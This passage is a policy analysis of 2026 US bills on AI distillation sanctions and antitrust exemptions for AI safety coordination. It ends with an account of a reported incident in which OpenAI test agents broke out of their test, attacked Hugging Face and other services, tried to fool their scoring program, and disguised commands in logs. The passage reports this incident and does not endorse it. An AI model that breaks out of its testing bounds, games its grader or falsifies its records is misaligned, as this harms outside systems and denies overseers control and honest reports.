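Neither chamber appears to have voted on its bill separately. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. The Senate bill's official record lists nothing after its referral to the Banking Committee. In November, lawmakers circulated parts of the BLADE Act for inclusion in the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The BLADE Act and the House bill both expire with this Congress in early January. Democrats won the Senate in November's elections,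 so Kim and Cortez Masto will be in the majority if they reintroduce the BLADE Act.

### Applying the Senate bill to one laboratory

Suppose the BLADE Act applied to the Beijing laboratory that bought a million answers, mostly about programming, through a Hong Kong reseller. The reseller spread the requests over 1,500 accounts under invented names and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests.

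The Commerce Department would have little trouble showing that these facts meet most of the definition. The model is closed and American, the laboratory is in China, and the use of invented names is enough to meet the requirement about the copier's methods. Officials would not have to identify a trade secret, and the need to do so is the main weakness of a case under existing law.

Purpose would be harder to prove. The laboratory could say that its engineers used the model for ordinary programming. A hundred engineers working through a reseller would also generate heavy traffic, concentrate on programming, use many accounts and be busiest before a product launch. They would match every circumstance on the bill's list even if they never trained a model on the answers. Requests to grade another model's answers would be better evidence of purpose.

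The case would be most likely to fail when officials tried to link the accounts to the laboratory. The developer sees the reseller's internet addresses and payment details, and may be able to show that the accounts are false without learning who ordered the answers. Anthropic says it traced some campaigns through payment methods and request data that matched particular researchers, but a more careful reseller could remove those clues. Unless the intelligence agencies had other evidence, Commerce might be able to name only the reseller.

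Sanctions would do little to a reseller that has no use for American chips and can reopen under another name. A reseller in Singapore might avoid them altogether, because the assessment covers account suppliers only if they are in a country such as China, controlled by a company there, or copying a model themselves. An independent Singaporean firm that only sold accounts would meet none of these conditions, so officials would have to show that it worked under the laboratory's direction or helped with the copying.

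The developer could also decide not to report the laboratory, because its own records might reveal how it detects copiers, or that it had earned money from thousands of false accounts before noticing them. If the copying took place after the first assessment, Commerce would have to investigate but would have no deadline to reach a conclusion.

Even if Commerce named the laboratory, the president could grant it a waiver. Without a waiver, the penalties would apply to the laboratory but would not recover the answers. If the laboratory had already published its new model's weights, other companies could keep using and improving the model.

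### The argument for penalties

Copying a model costs very little compared with what a laboratory can gain from it, and the most a developer can do without going to court is close the accounts used for copying. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the House bill, argues that sanctions would make copying cost more than it yields. It also describes distillation as a way around chip export controls. The Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026) makes the same connection and presents the BLADE Act alongside his bills to restrict chipmaking equipment and raise penalties for export violations.

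Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, thinks Chinese companies may be staying six to twelve months behind on purpose. He told Johnson (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026) that they could copy American models for 5% to 10% of the cost, then pull ahead if the American market faltered. If he is right, the companies have little reason to stop until copying becomes more expensive. But he gave no source for his percentages, and copying alone probably can't keep a company that close, since the student models that gained most in the 2025 experiments were already strong.

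Harrigan's own bill, with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is milder and would not impose sanctions. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to distinguish harmful distillation from the ordinary sharing of models. Sanctions can deter a laboratory only if it expects to be caught, whereas better defences would also work against a copier that nobody could identify.

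### Wrongly accusing a laboratory

Just Security observes that Entity List and IEEPA decisions often rest on classified evidence. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the technology think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado worries that the public list would rely on AI companies' accusations against competing laboratories, without independent checks. A mistake could harm an innocent firm and lead to legal challenges abroad, so she wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name while keeping its intelligence sources secret.

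Supporters can reply that several departments would examine the evidence, and that the intelligence agencies have already named six Chinese companies. A report to Congress would also provide a fuller public record than a sanctions decision usually does. Just Security argues that regular reports would make the accusations harder to dismiss, because the debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied.

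But several departments can rely on the same company's records. Maldonado's amendment would let outsiders check at least part of the reasoning, and it is more necessary for the BLADE Act than for the House bill she was writing about. The House bill would let officials name a laboratory on fairly strong evidence and wait for more before imposing sanctions. Naming a laboratory under the BLADE Act would trigger the penalties, so cautious officials might choose not to name any.

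IAPS proposes smaller changes to the House bill's assessment. It wants the bill to explicitly let departments share the companies' confidential reports with one another, which would help officials compare them with other intelligence. It also wants the assessment updated at least once a year for five years, instead of annually for three as the bill requires. Finally, it wants a study of how to prevent and respond to copying, as well as how to detect it. The BLADE Act, introduced about three months later, contains none of these changes.

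### Researchers and ordinary customers

Maldonado also objects that both the definition and the sanctions depend on the companies' terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies, change often and forbid many things that pose little danger. A company could expand the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms.

In the *s1* experiment, researchers trained a model on 1,000 answers from Google's Gemini. A doctoral student in Paris who did the same with a closed American model whose terms forbade it would meet the BLADE Act's definition, but a student who did so in the United States would not. The Commerce Department is very unlikely to investigate either student. If it did identify the one in Paris, though, the president would have to freeze her American property or send Congress a waiver.

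FDD Action replies that the House bill protects legitimate research by exempting distillation that the model's owner has approved. The BLADE Act has the same exemption. But the exemption lets the owner decide which research is legitimate, and the owner may not want anyone to study its model's weaknesses or build a competitor. Toner told senators that the industry largely accepts academic distillation, even though companies' terms may forbid it.

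Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's abilities, and would explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development. Her definition would still cover the laboratory in Beijing, but not the student who used an honest account. A large foreign company could copy a model under its own name without facing sanctions, at least until the developer banned it. That seems acceptable, because the developer would know who its customer was and could sue.

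Maldonado's last amendment would have the bill say that the government is not engaging in fraudulent copying when it removes restrictions by retraining a model it has bought or licensed. She already considers the two quite different, but wants Congress to make the distinction explicit. The Defense Department has a reason to retrain models this way because it wants them without usage rules that limit lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military requests.

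### Companies that need little from the United States

The penalties would affect each laboratory differently. A freeze could seriously hurt Alibaba because it does business with American customers, banks and suppliers. A laboratory that sells mainly in China, publishes its weights and trains on Chinese chips would lose much less. The Entity List matters most to companies that want American chips, but the supply of those chips was already shrinking. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved 75,000 advanced AI chips for Alibaba by May but none had shipped, and that Nvidia later stopped sending H200 chips to China.

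If Congress also passed the chip restrictions it was considering in December, every Chinese laboratory would lose access to the best American chips, whether or not it copied models. Adding a laboratory to the Entity List would then mainly threaten its access to older products. These still matter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October. But laboratories would have less reason to stop copying models to stay off the list, because they would lose the best chips either way.

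Another weakness, according to an analysis cited by Just Security, is that sanctions on the few laboratories that copy American models would not easily reach the other Chinese companies that benefit, because Chinese companies learn from one another's published methods and open-weight models. Sanctions could also harm American companies. Cloud providers would have to check whether customers were connected to a listed laboratory, and businesses that had built products on Chinese open-weight models would not know whether they could keep using them. The Just Security article still supports sanctions, but with licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

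IAPS also proposes barring federal agencies from using models made by any "entity of concern", with exceptions for national security and research. That term covers every company based in China, so the ban would apply even to Chinese developers that had never copied anything. It would probably not change Chinese laboratories' plans, since few can expect much business from American agencies.

IAPS also proposes that the law treat everyone identified under the House bill as having taken part in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. This would help make sanctions available under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act without requiring anyone to show that a model's answers contain a trade secret. The proposal would add little to the BLADE Act, which already requires a freeze, and would make Maldonado's concern about weak evidence more serious.

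### Retaliation and the president's choice

China could respond to sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals or investigating American companies. The risk of retaliation is greatest with a company as large as Alibaba, which is also one of the few that the penalties would seriously hurt. A president might reasonably decide that punishing Alibaba was not worth a new trade dispute.

The Just Security article therefore favors the House bill's optional sanctions. The president could offer to withhold them if a laboratory promised to stop copying models, then impose them if it broke the promise. The article argues that mandatory sanctions would remove this leverage. The BLADE Act's waiver would preserve some of it, because the president could exempt a laboratory that had agreed to stop.

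Optional powers can also go unused. Commerce added nobody to the Entity List in the eight months before late June 2026, although officials could already have listed the laboratories that Anthropic accused in February. The House bill would let a president leave a named copier alone without giving a reason, while the BLADE Act would make him explain each waiver to Congress, so inaction would be harder to hide. But Commerce decides whom to name, and if it named nobody, the president would have no waivers to explain.

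## The bill to let AI companies share threat information

Sanctions under the BLADE Act would depend on identifying who copied a model, and the evidence is often spread among competitors. Developers could compare records, but their lawyers worry that doing so might breach antitrust law. On 23 July 2026, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, who in April had questioned nine AI companies about espionage, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105) to remove that worry. Its House counterpart, H.R. 9914, is from Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides.

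The bill would create two antitrust exemptions. One would let companies share information about serious AI risks. The other, which would change the law far more, would let them agree to delay or limit a model.

### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, as illegal "per se" and do not consider arguments about their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Anyone who proves that an illegal agreement injured their business can collect three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the clearest violations.

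Courts would normally judge an exchange of data on suspicious accounts under the rule of reason, and would usually allow it. Competitors couldn't use the data to decide what to charge, and customers benefit when a service has less fraud. But a list of suspicious accounts is also a list of customers, and two competitors who turn away the same buyer in the same week may appear to have agreed on a boycott.

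*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, attributes much of the problem to uncertainty about antitrust law. An engineer who spots an attack may need to warn someone at another company the same day, but a lawyer needs much longer to judge the facts. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance, but this often takes months. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and had not replaced them when Schiff and Banks introduced their bill.

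Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust law had made the members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Smaller developers and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) don't belong to the forum.

Antitrust officials describe a smaller danger. In April, reporters asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about news that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copiers. He said only that the division monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September, Stanley Woodward headed the division and was inviting laboratories to bring him their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who ran it under President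 Biden, said that legitimate security work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both Woodward and Kanter.

OpenAI seemed to agree. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

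The legal risk from sharing account data is therefore probably small. The Just Security article cites no case in which anyone sued or prosecuted a company for sharing security information, though its writers have every reason to look for one. Fear of legal action probably matters most to small developers that cannot afford a legal review of every message. But a friendly official cannot promise that nobody will sue, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring their own cases.

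An agreement to delay a model is much riskier. It reduces what customers can buy, so a court might treat it as illegal per se, and safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to companies considering a joint slowdown, warns that such a plan could count as an agreement to restrict output.

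### The six risks

Both exemptions in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* depend on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". This means the potential for AI to:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponised, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
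- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect likely on security or public health;
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to monitor, contain or shut it down;
- improve AI autonomously, or substantially help it to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes;
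- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries or an entity it controls.

The sponsors introduced the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying, but most of the risks it lists concern what AI systems might do themselves. Companies could use the bill to share information about models that evade their operators' control, but not to agree on limits to deepfakes, fraud or job losses, unless the same model also posed one of the listed risks.

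The bill's wording on foreign copiers does not clearly cover DeepSeek and Moonshot. It applies to countries and the entities they own, control or direct, and both companies are private. American agencies judged in September that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, which is not the same as directing it. A laboratory sharing data about Moonshot could argue that the bill requires only the potential for a copied model to reach the Chinese state, or that the copy might help with cyberattacks. A court would probably accept one of these arguments, but a cautious lawyer would still have to work through them, causing the delay the bill is meant to spare companies. The BLADE Act avoids the problem by covering any foreign party in China.

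### Two laboratories compare a proxy network

Suppose laboratory A finds 2,000 accounts that a Hong Kong reseller opened under false names. It sends laboratory B the accounts' internet addresses, the pattern in their email names, and hashes of their prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so B can check whether it received an identical prompt without A revealing the prompt itself. B searches its records and finds 900 accounts with the same markers.

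The exemption would cover this exchange if the laboratories acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Under the bill, a purpose is exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. The laboratories could also exchange "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff, so A could lend B its detection program and an engineer to run it.

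B would have to use the list only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. In practice it should keep the list away from its sales staff, because A may have flagged some honest customers whom B would like to win. If B's sales staff used the list, B would lose the exemption. A would probably keep its own exemption, since this condition applies only to the company that receives the information.

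A customer whose account B closed by mistake could still sue. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove, on a more-likely-than-not standard, that they acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill allows. They might spend months handing over documents before a judge ruled on the defence. The bill would therefore improve their chances of winning a lawsuit but wouldn't prevent one. The exemption also applies only to antitrust law, so privacy laws and the companies' contracts with customers would still limit what A could send.

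The bill is also unclear about what A and B may do next. Each could decide on its own to close the accounts. But if they agreed to refuse the reseller's business, a court might call that a boycott, which the information-sharing exemption expressly does not permit. A joint blacklist is the obvious use for a shared list, but the companies might have to rely instead on the exemption for delays and limits, arguing that a blacklist limits the "use" of AI. That exemption would require them to notify the Justice Department before acting.

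### Three laboratories delay a release

Suppose companies A, B and C have each built a model that is far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Each wants to spend 60 days testing its model and letting trusted partners repair the flaws it finds, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to the other two. Waiting alone also does little against distillation because, as Just Security points out, a copier who cannot query one model can learn much the same from another of similar ability. The three therefore agree to wait together.

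Under the bill, the companies would first have to send the assistant attorney general in charge of the antitrust division a written notice specifying the risk, in this case an offensive cyber weapon, and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the Justice Department's approval or have to wait, so they could begin the delay the same day they sent the notice. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

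The department would have to keep the notice secret, could not release it under the Freedom of Information Act, and could use it only to seek an injunction. Secrecy makes sense because a notice might describe a dangerous ability before anyone has a defence against it. But a customer or competitor harmed by the delay might never learn that the companies had agreed on it. The bill preserves private lawsuits over conduct outside the exemption, but someone who doesn't know about the conduct is unlikely to sue. Read literally, the limit on use would also stop the department from giving the notice to CAISI to help it test the models.

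If the attorney general asked a court to stop the delay, the companies would have to prove their purpose. Even if they did, the government could win by showing that the delay was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. It might be able to show this if hospitals needed the model to repair flaws that criminals were already exploiting. It could not win merely by showing that the delay had cost customers a lot of money.

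Purpose would be hard to prove because a delay is often profitable. If C were six weeks behind A and B, the agreement would give it time to catch up, and all three could keep selling their older models without facing a better one. One email in which C's executives welcomed the extra time might persuade a judge that their purpose was partly commercial. The bill does not specify whether A and B would then lose the exemption too, so each company would have to consider its competitors' motives as well as its own before joining.

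### Where the bar on price-fixing stops

The bill exempts information sharing in subsection (a)(1) and delays in subsection (a)(2). It states that the sharing exemption does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, but it sets no such limit on the exemption for delays. A one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as still illegal but omits the difference between the two exemptions.

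The omission may have a practical reason. An agreement to offer a model only to trusted customers resembles a boycott of everyone else, so applying the whole bar to delays and limits could defeat the exemption. But courts often infer that Congress acted deliberately when it put a restriction in one clause and left it out of the next, so a defendant could argue that even a boycott or a division of the market is lawful if it limits AI for security reasons.

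Price-fixing would be the hardest of these agreements to defend. Three companies might argue that a high minimum price keeps casual users away from a dangerous model. But they would also profit from that price, so they could hardly prove that security was their only purpose.

A boycott is more worrying because the companies might sincerely believe in it. The bill covers limits on developing or training "artificial intelligence" but doesn't say it must be the companies' own. Three laboratories and a cloud provider could agree to deny computing power to a fourth developer they considered reckless. If they proved that security was their exclusive purpose, the bill's literal wording would protect them, and the fourth developer would have no right to see the notice. Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly and might not extend this one that far. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting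 the exemption to the parties' own models and barring price-fixing in both subsections.

### The cybersecurity law of 2015

Companies once had the same fear of antitrust liability about sharing information on computer attacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent this sharing. Mondaq notes that the statement covered technical material, such as the signatures of known attacks, not prices, customers or business plans. It did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which includes an antitrust exemption.

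*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, presents S. 5105 as following the 2015 act. That is fair for the information-sharing exemption, which borrows some of the act's wording and definitions, but the exemption for delays has no counterpart in the act. The table also includes an earlier version of the bill that Latta offered in June as an amendment to the House defence bill.

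| | 2015 cybersecurity act | Latta's amendment | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies may share | Signs of cyber threats, defensive measures and related help | Information and help on six AI risks | The same, with distillation added to the risk of foreign theft |
| Agreements to delay a product | Not covered | Companies may exchange information to coordinate a delay | Companies may agree on a delay |
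| Who receives notice of a delay | Does not apply | The Justice Department and the FTC | The Justice Department |
| Who must prove the purpose | Not specified | The companies | The companies |
| What the bar on price-fixing and boycotts covers | The whole act | Sharing only | Sharing only |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it | None | None |

The 2015 act also bars companies from exchanging customer lists and information about future competitive plans. S. 5105 leaves out both prohibitions, probably because it could not work with them. The markers of suspicious accounts are partly a customer list, and a release date is a competitive plan. The 2015 act also protects companies from other kinds of lawsuit over the information they share, but in return they must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. S. 5105 includes neither that protection nor that duty.

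By early December 2026, even the older law was about to lapse. In November, a coalition of 35 business associations had asked Congress to keep a section of the House defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Latta's amendment, in the U.S. House text of 18 June, gave the government more power to intervene. If the attorney general or the FTC determined that companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", the companies would have lost their exemption, and either agency could have asked a court to stop any exchange that breached antitrust law. Under S. 5105, a court would have to find that the companies had failed to prove their purpose, or that their conduct increased AI risks. The bill gives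 companies more certainty, but it removes the clause that would have let officials weigh harm to competition.

The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so filing the amendment did not put it in the House bill. Five weeks later, Latta and Whitesides introduced their separate bill.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption had since been removed. Two days earlier, however, NDTV Profit had cited an unnamed source as saying that the Schiff–Banks bill was now part of an annual defence bill.

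Either way, the full Senate had not approved the exemption. A vote to begin debate on its defence bill failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against when 60 were needed, after Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues listed four bills whose text lawmakers were circulating for the final version. S. 5105 was not among them, but the list concerned chip exports and copying, so its absence is only weak evidence that the exemption had been dropped.

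S. 5105 went to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists no later action. Like the BLADE Act, it expires when this Congress ends.

### Who supports the exemption and who fears it

Supporters mainly argue that companies have little time. Meserole testified that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. Distillation probably explains only part of the decline, but even a few extra weeks could help defenders fix software before attackers can use a freely available model against it.

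Google endorsed the bill in July, along with trade associations and several groups concerned with AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the sponsors' list. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the advocacy groups, argued that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they could coordinate without legal risk. This is one of the better arguments for the bill, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is silent because it fears antitrust law or because it would rather not help a competitor.

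Just Security adds that companies could use the exemption to give the government more time to test a model before release. A company that gave officials 90 days while its competitors gave 30 would be at a disadvantage, so it has a reason to give 90 only if the others agree to do the same.

Opposition grew after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most capable models. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and accused the companies of seeking barriers to new competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared that concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig (2026) reported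 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

*The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, explains how safety rules could shut out a rival. A company that helps set the test for a dangerous ability also influences whether and when its competitor's model passes. The large companies can better withstand a long delay because they have older products to sell in the meantime. The article also points to ties between the large companies, such as Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

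Supporters can reply that Ferguson was attacking Amodei's proposal, whereas S. 5105 has safeguards and a defined list of risks. This reply works for the exchange of account data, which does little to keep anyone out of the market. It works less well for delays, because the bill expressly covers agreements to limit development and training, and autonomous improvement is one of its six risks. The largest companies could use the bill for much of the slowdown that Amodei wants, provided they notified the Justice Department and could prove their purpose.

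The critics' answer also has a weakness. Kanter thinks AI companies can deliver safe products without coordinating, and Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, thinks existing laws already deal with dangerous ones. Each company is free to slow down by itself, but it then bears all the losses from waiting while its competitors gain customers. A government rule that bound every developer would solve this without relying on the companies' motives, but Congress would have to agree on much more than an antitrust exemption.

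The agencies could act on account data without Congress. The Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety in September, and a statement like the one from 2014 would reassure many company lawyers. According to Mondaq, courts can find such guidance persuasive even in private lawsuits. To give companies firmer protection, Congress could pass the information-sharing exemption alone and leave the argument about slowdowns for another bill.

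### Federal guidance as a lighter option

The October House bill from Pat Harrigan and Whitesides, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would be less demanding. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop voluntary standards against distillation, and would create an "AI Cybersecurity Roundtable" at the institute where government and industry would work out how to defend critical infrastructure with AI. Harrigan told Johnson that he wants the roundtable to include independent security experts as well as the leading AI companies.

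If a public standard described how to detect copiers, each company could adopt it without making an agreement with its competitors. Small developers would get the same advice as large ones. But a laboratory could not learn from a standard that a reseller had attacked another laboratory the day before, and the reseller could read the standard too. Harrigan and Whitesides also support H.R. 9914, so they probably see guidance as an addition to shared intelligence. Johnson's report of 22 October lists no Senate sponsor for the AI Cyber Defense Act, so the bill has little chance of becoming law before this Congress ends.

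## Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

The senators who wrote bills on copying and information sharing saw AI companies mainly as targets, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, opened an investigation as chairman of the Homeland Security committee's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. He gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over internal records.

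Neither Hawley nor OpenAI had made any reply from the company public by early December. In the meantime, Hawley held a hearing on who should pay for such attacks and announced a bill to make AI developers liable for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an outsider had broken into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own, according to a letter to the company from Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat in the House. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with their guardrails lowered. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, the company said that an internal research model it did not intend to release had driven most of the activity. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the models also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four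 other public services, though OpenAI found no wider effects there.

The fullest outside account came on 26 August from METR, a non-profit that works with AI laboratories to study their models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

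Because of an unintended fault in the test, many of the agents had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and the researchers think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. According to Casar, none of them alerted a human.

### What METR found and what Hawley inferred

Hawley wrote that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let its tests continue, which he called reckless. METR's report does not establish this, because its researchers studied what the agents did and why but did not determine when OpenAI found out.

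Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and used AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers did not examine earlier incidents, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's internal investigation. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

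Mother Jones presents Hawley's charge as a finding of the METR investigation, but Solender and Curi (2026), whose Axios article *Scoop* first reported the probe, say that he was responding to OpenAI's own account of the incident. OpenAI's account is the better source of evidence for the charge. Casar (2026) drew three dates from the published reports in a second letter, dated 2 September. Agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. OpenAI continued its evaluations each time. On 7 July, two days after the second alert, it launched the test that led to the attack.

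These dates make Hawley's inference plausible but don't prove it. A security system can raise an alert that nobody reads, and an engineer who does read it may attribute it to a faulty setting. In law, recklessness usually means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it. Hawley would need to show that someone at OpenAI understood what the agents were doing, had the authority to stop the tests, and chose not to.

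Another piece of evidence supports Hawley. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Blumenthal (2026), the researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of the posts by June and taken steps to cut off access. If they are right, someone at the company knew weeks before the attack that its agents were communicating where they should not. OpenAI does seem to have missed the break-in itself at the time. Casar and his colleagues concluded from the two companies' disclosures that several days passed before OpenAI became aware of it.

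Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about its internal model. He said this model was involved in 95% of the attack activity and the outside researchers could not query it. METR stated that, apart from the redactions marked in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Both statements can be true, because METR drew conclusions about how the agents behaved in one week, and Hawley wants to know more about the model itself.

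Wijk and colleagues at METR also acknowledged that a report like theirs might discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers. They wrote that this concern had affected their judgement while drafting and redacting the report, though they stood by their conclusions. A Senate subcommittee does not need a company's goodwill for its next investigation, which is one of the better reasons for a separate inquiry.

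### The sixteen questions

To establish when OpenAI knew about the incident, Hawley mainly asked for a complete timeline, with exact times, from the first anomalous behaviour to containment and repair. He also asked the company to identify every model involved, describe the testing environment and explain how the agents had reached the internet. A timeline written in September is a reconstruction by the company under investigation. MeriTalk reports that Hawley also requested incident records and communications. These would show who had read the alerts and how they had interpreted them.

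The same records would help answer his question about why testing continued. OpenAI's staff may have believed after each alert that they had closed the gap, and they may also have worried that stopping would delay a release. The company could give the first explanation in a letter whether or not it was true, but messages sent at the time would be harder to dispute.

Hawley asked about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment, a public server or another outside system. He also asked about a second wave of attacks, on OpenAI's internal systems, which fell outside METR's review. An honest answer might be long, since Blumenthal quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. But "compromised" could cover anything from a break-in to a program that found an unintended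 shortcut in a test, so OpenAI would have some discretion over what to count.

Hawley asked how OpenAI prevents its agents from taking personal data, how it would protect critical infrastructure, and who is responsible when a similar incident happens. He wrote that agents might hack into banks and utilities. These questions connect a software test to disaster management, which helps keep the inquiry within the subcommittee's remit. He also asked why the outside auditors had received only limited access, and requested the agreements governing their work.

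Hawley's letter was more demanding than the ones Grassley and Banks had sent in April, which were mainly about policies. He asked OpenAI what had happened and requested documents that could contradict its answer.

Hawley may have asked for too much by including source code, training materials, and application and moderation logs. METR's specialists could not read 1,300 transcripts without AI help, and a subcommittee's staff would do no better with a larger collection. Some of the logs may also be false, because agents had found ways to disguise which commands they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsification, all of it small-scale. A request limited to emails and incident reports from late May to late July would have been more useful and harder for OpenAI to call burdensome.

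In the letter, Hawley also said he would investigate "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). He cited warnings from Anthropic researchers, three of whom had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Records from July could not confirm or refute that estimate. OpenAI told Kapko that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, and that the incident was a warning for the whole industry.

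### The requests from Casar, Blumenthal and Van Hollen

House members had written to OpenAI before Hawley did. On 31 July, Ogles (2026), the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, sent a fairly friendly letter about working with industry to secure the places where companies build and test models. Casar's letter followed on 10 August, signed by 28 other Democrats, including George Whitesides, a sponsor of the House bill on sharing threat information. They asked 23 questions and demanded that OpenAI publish the logs by 24 August.

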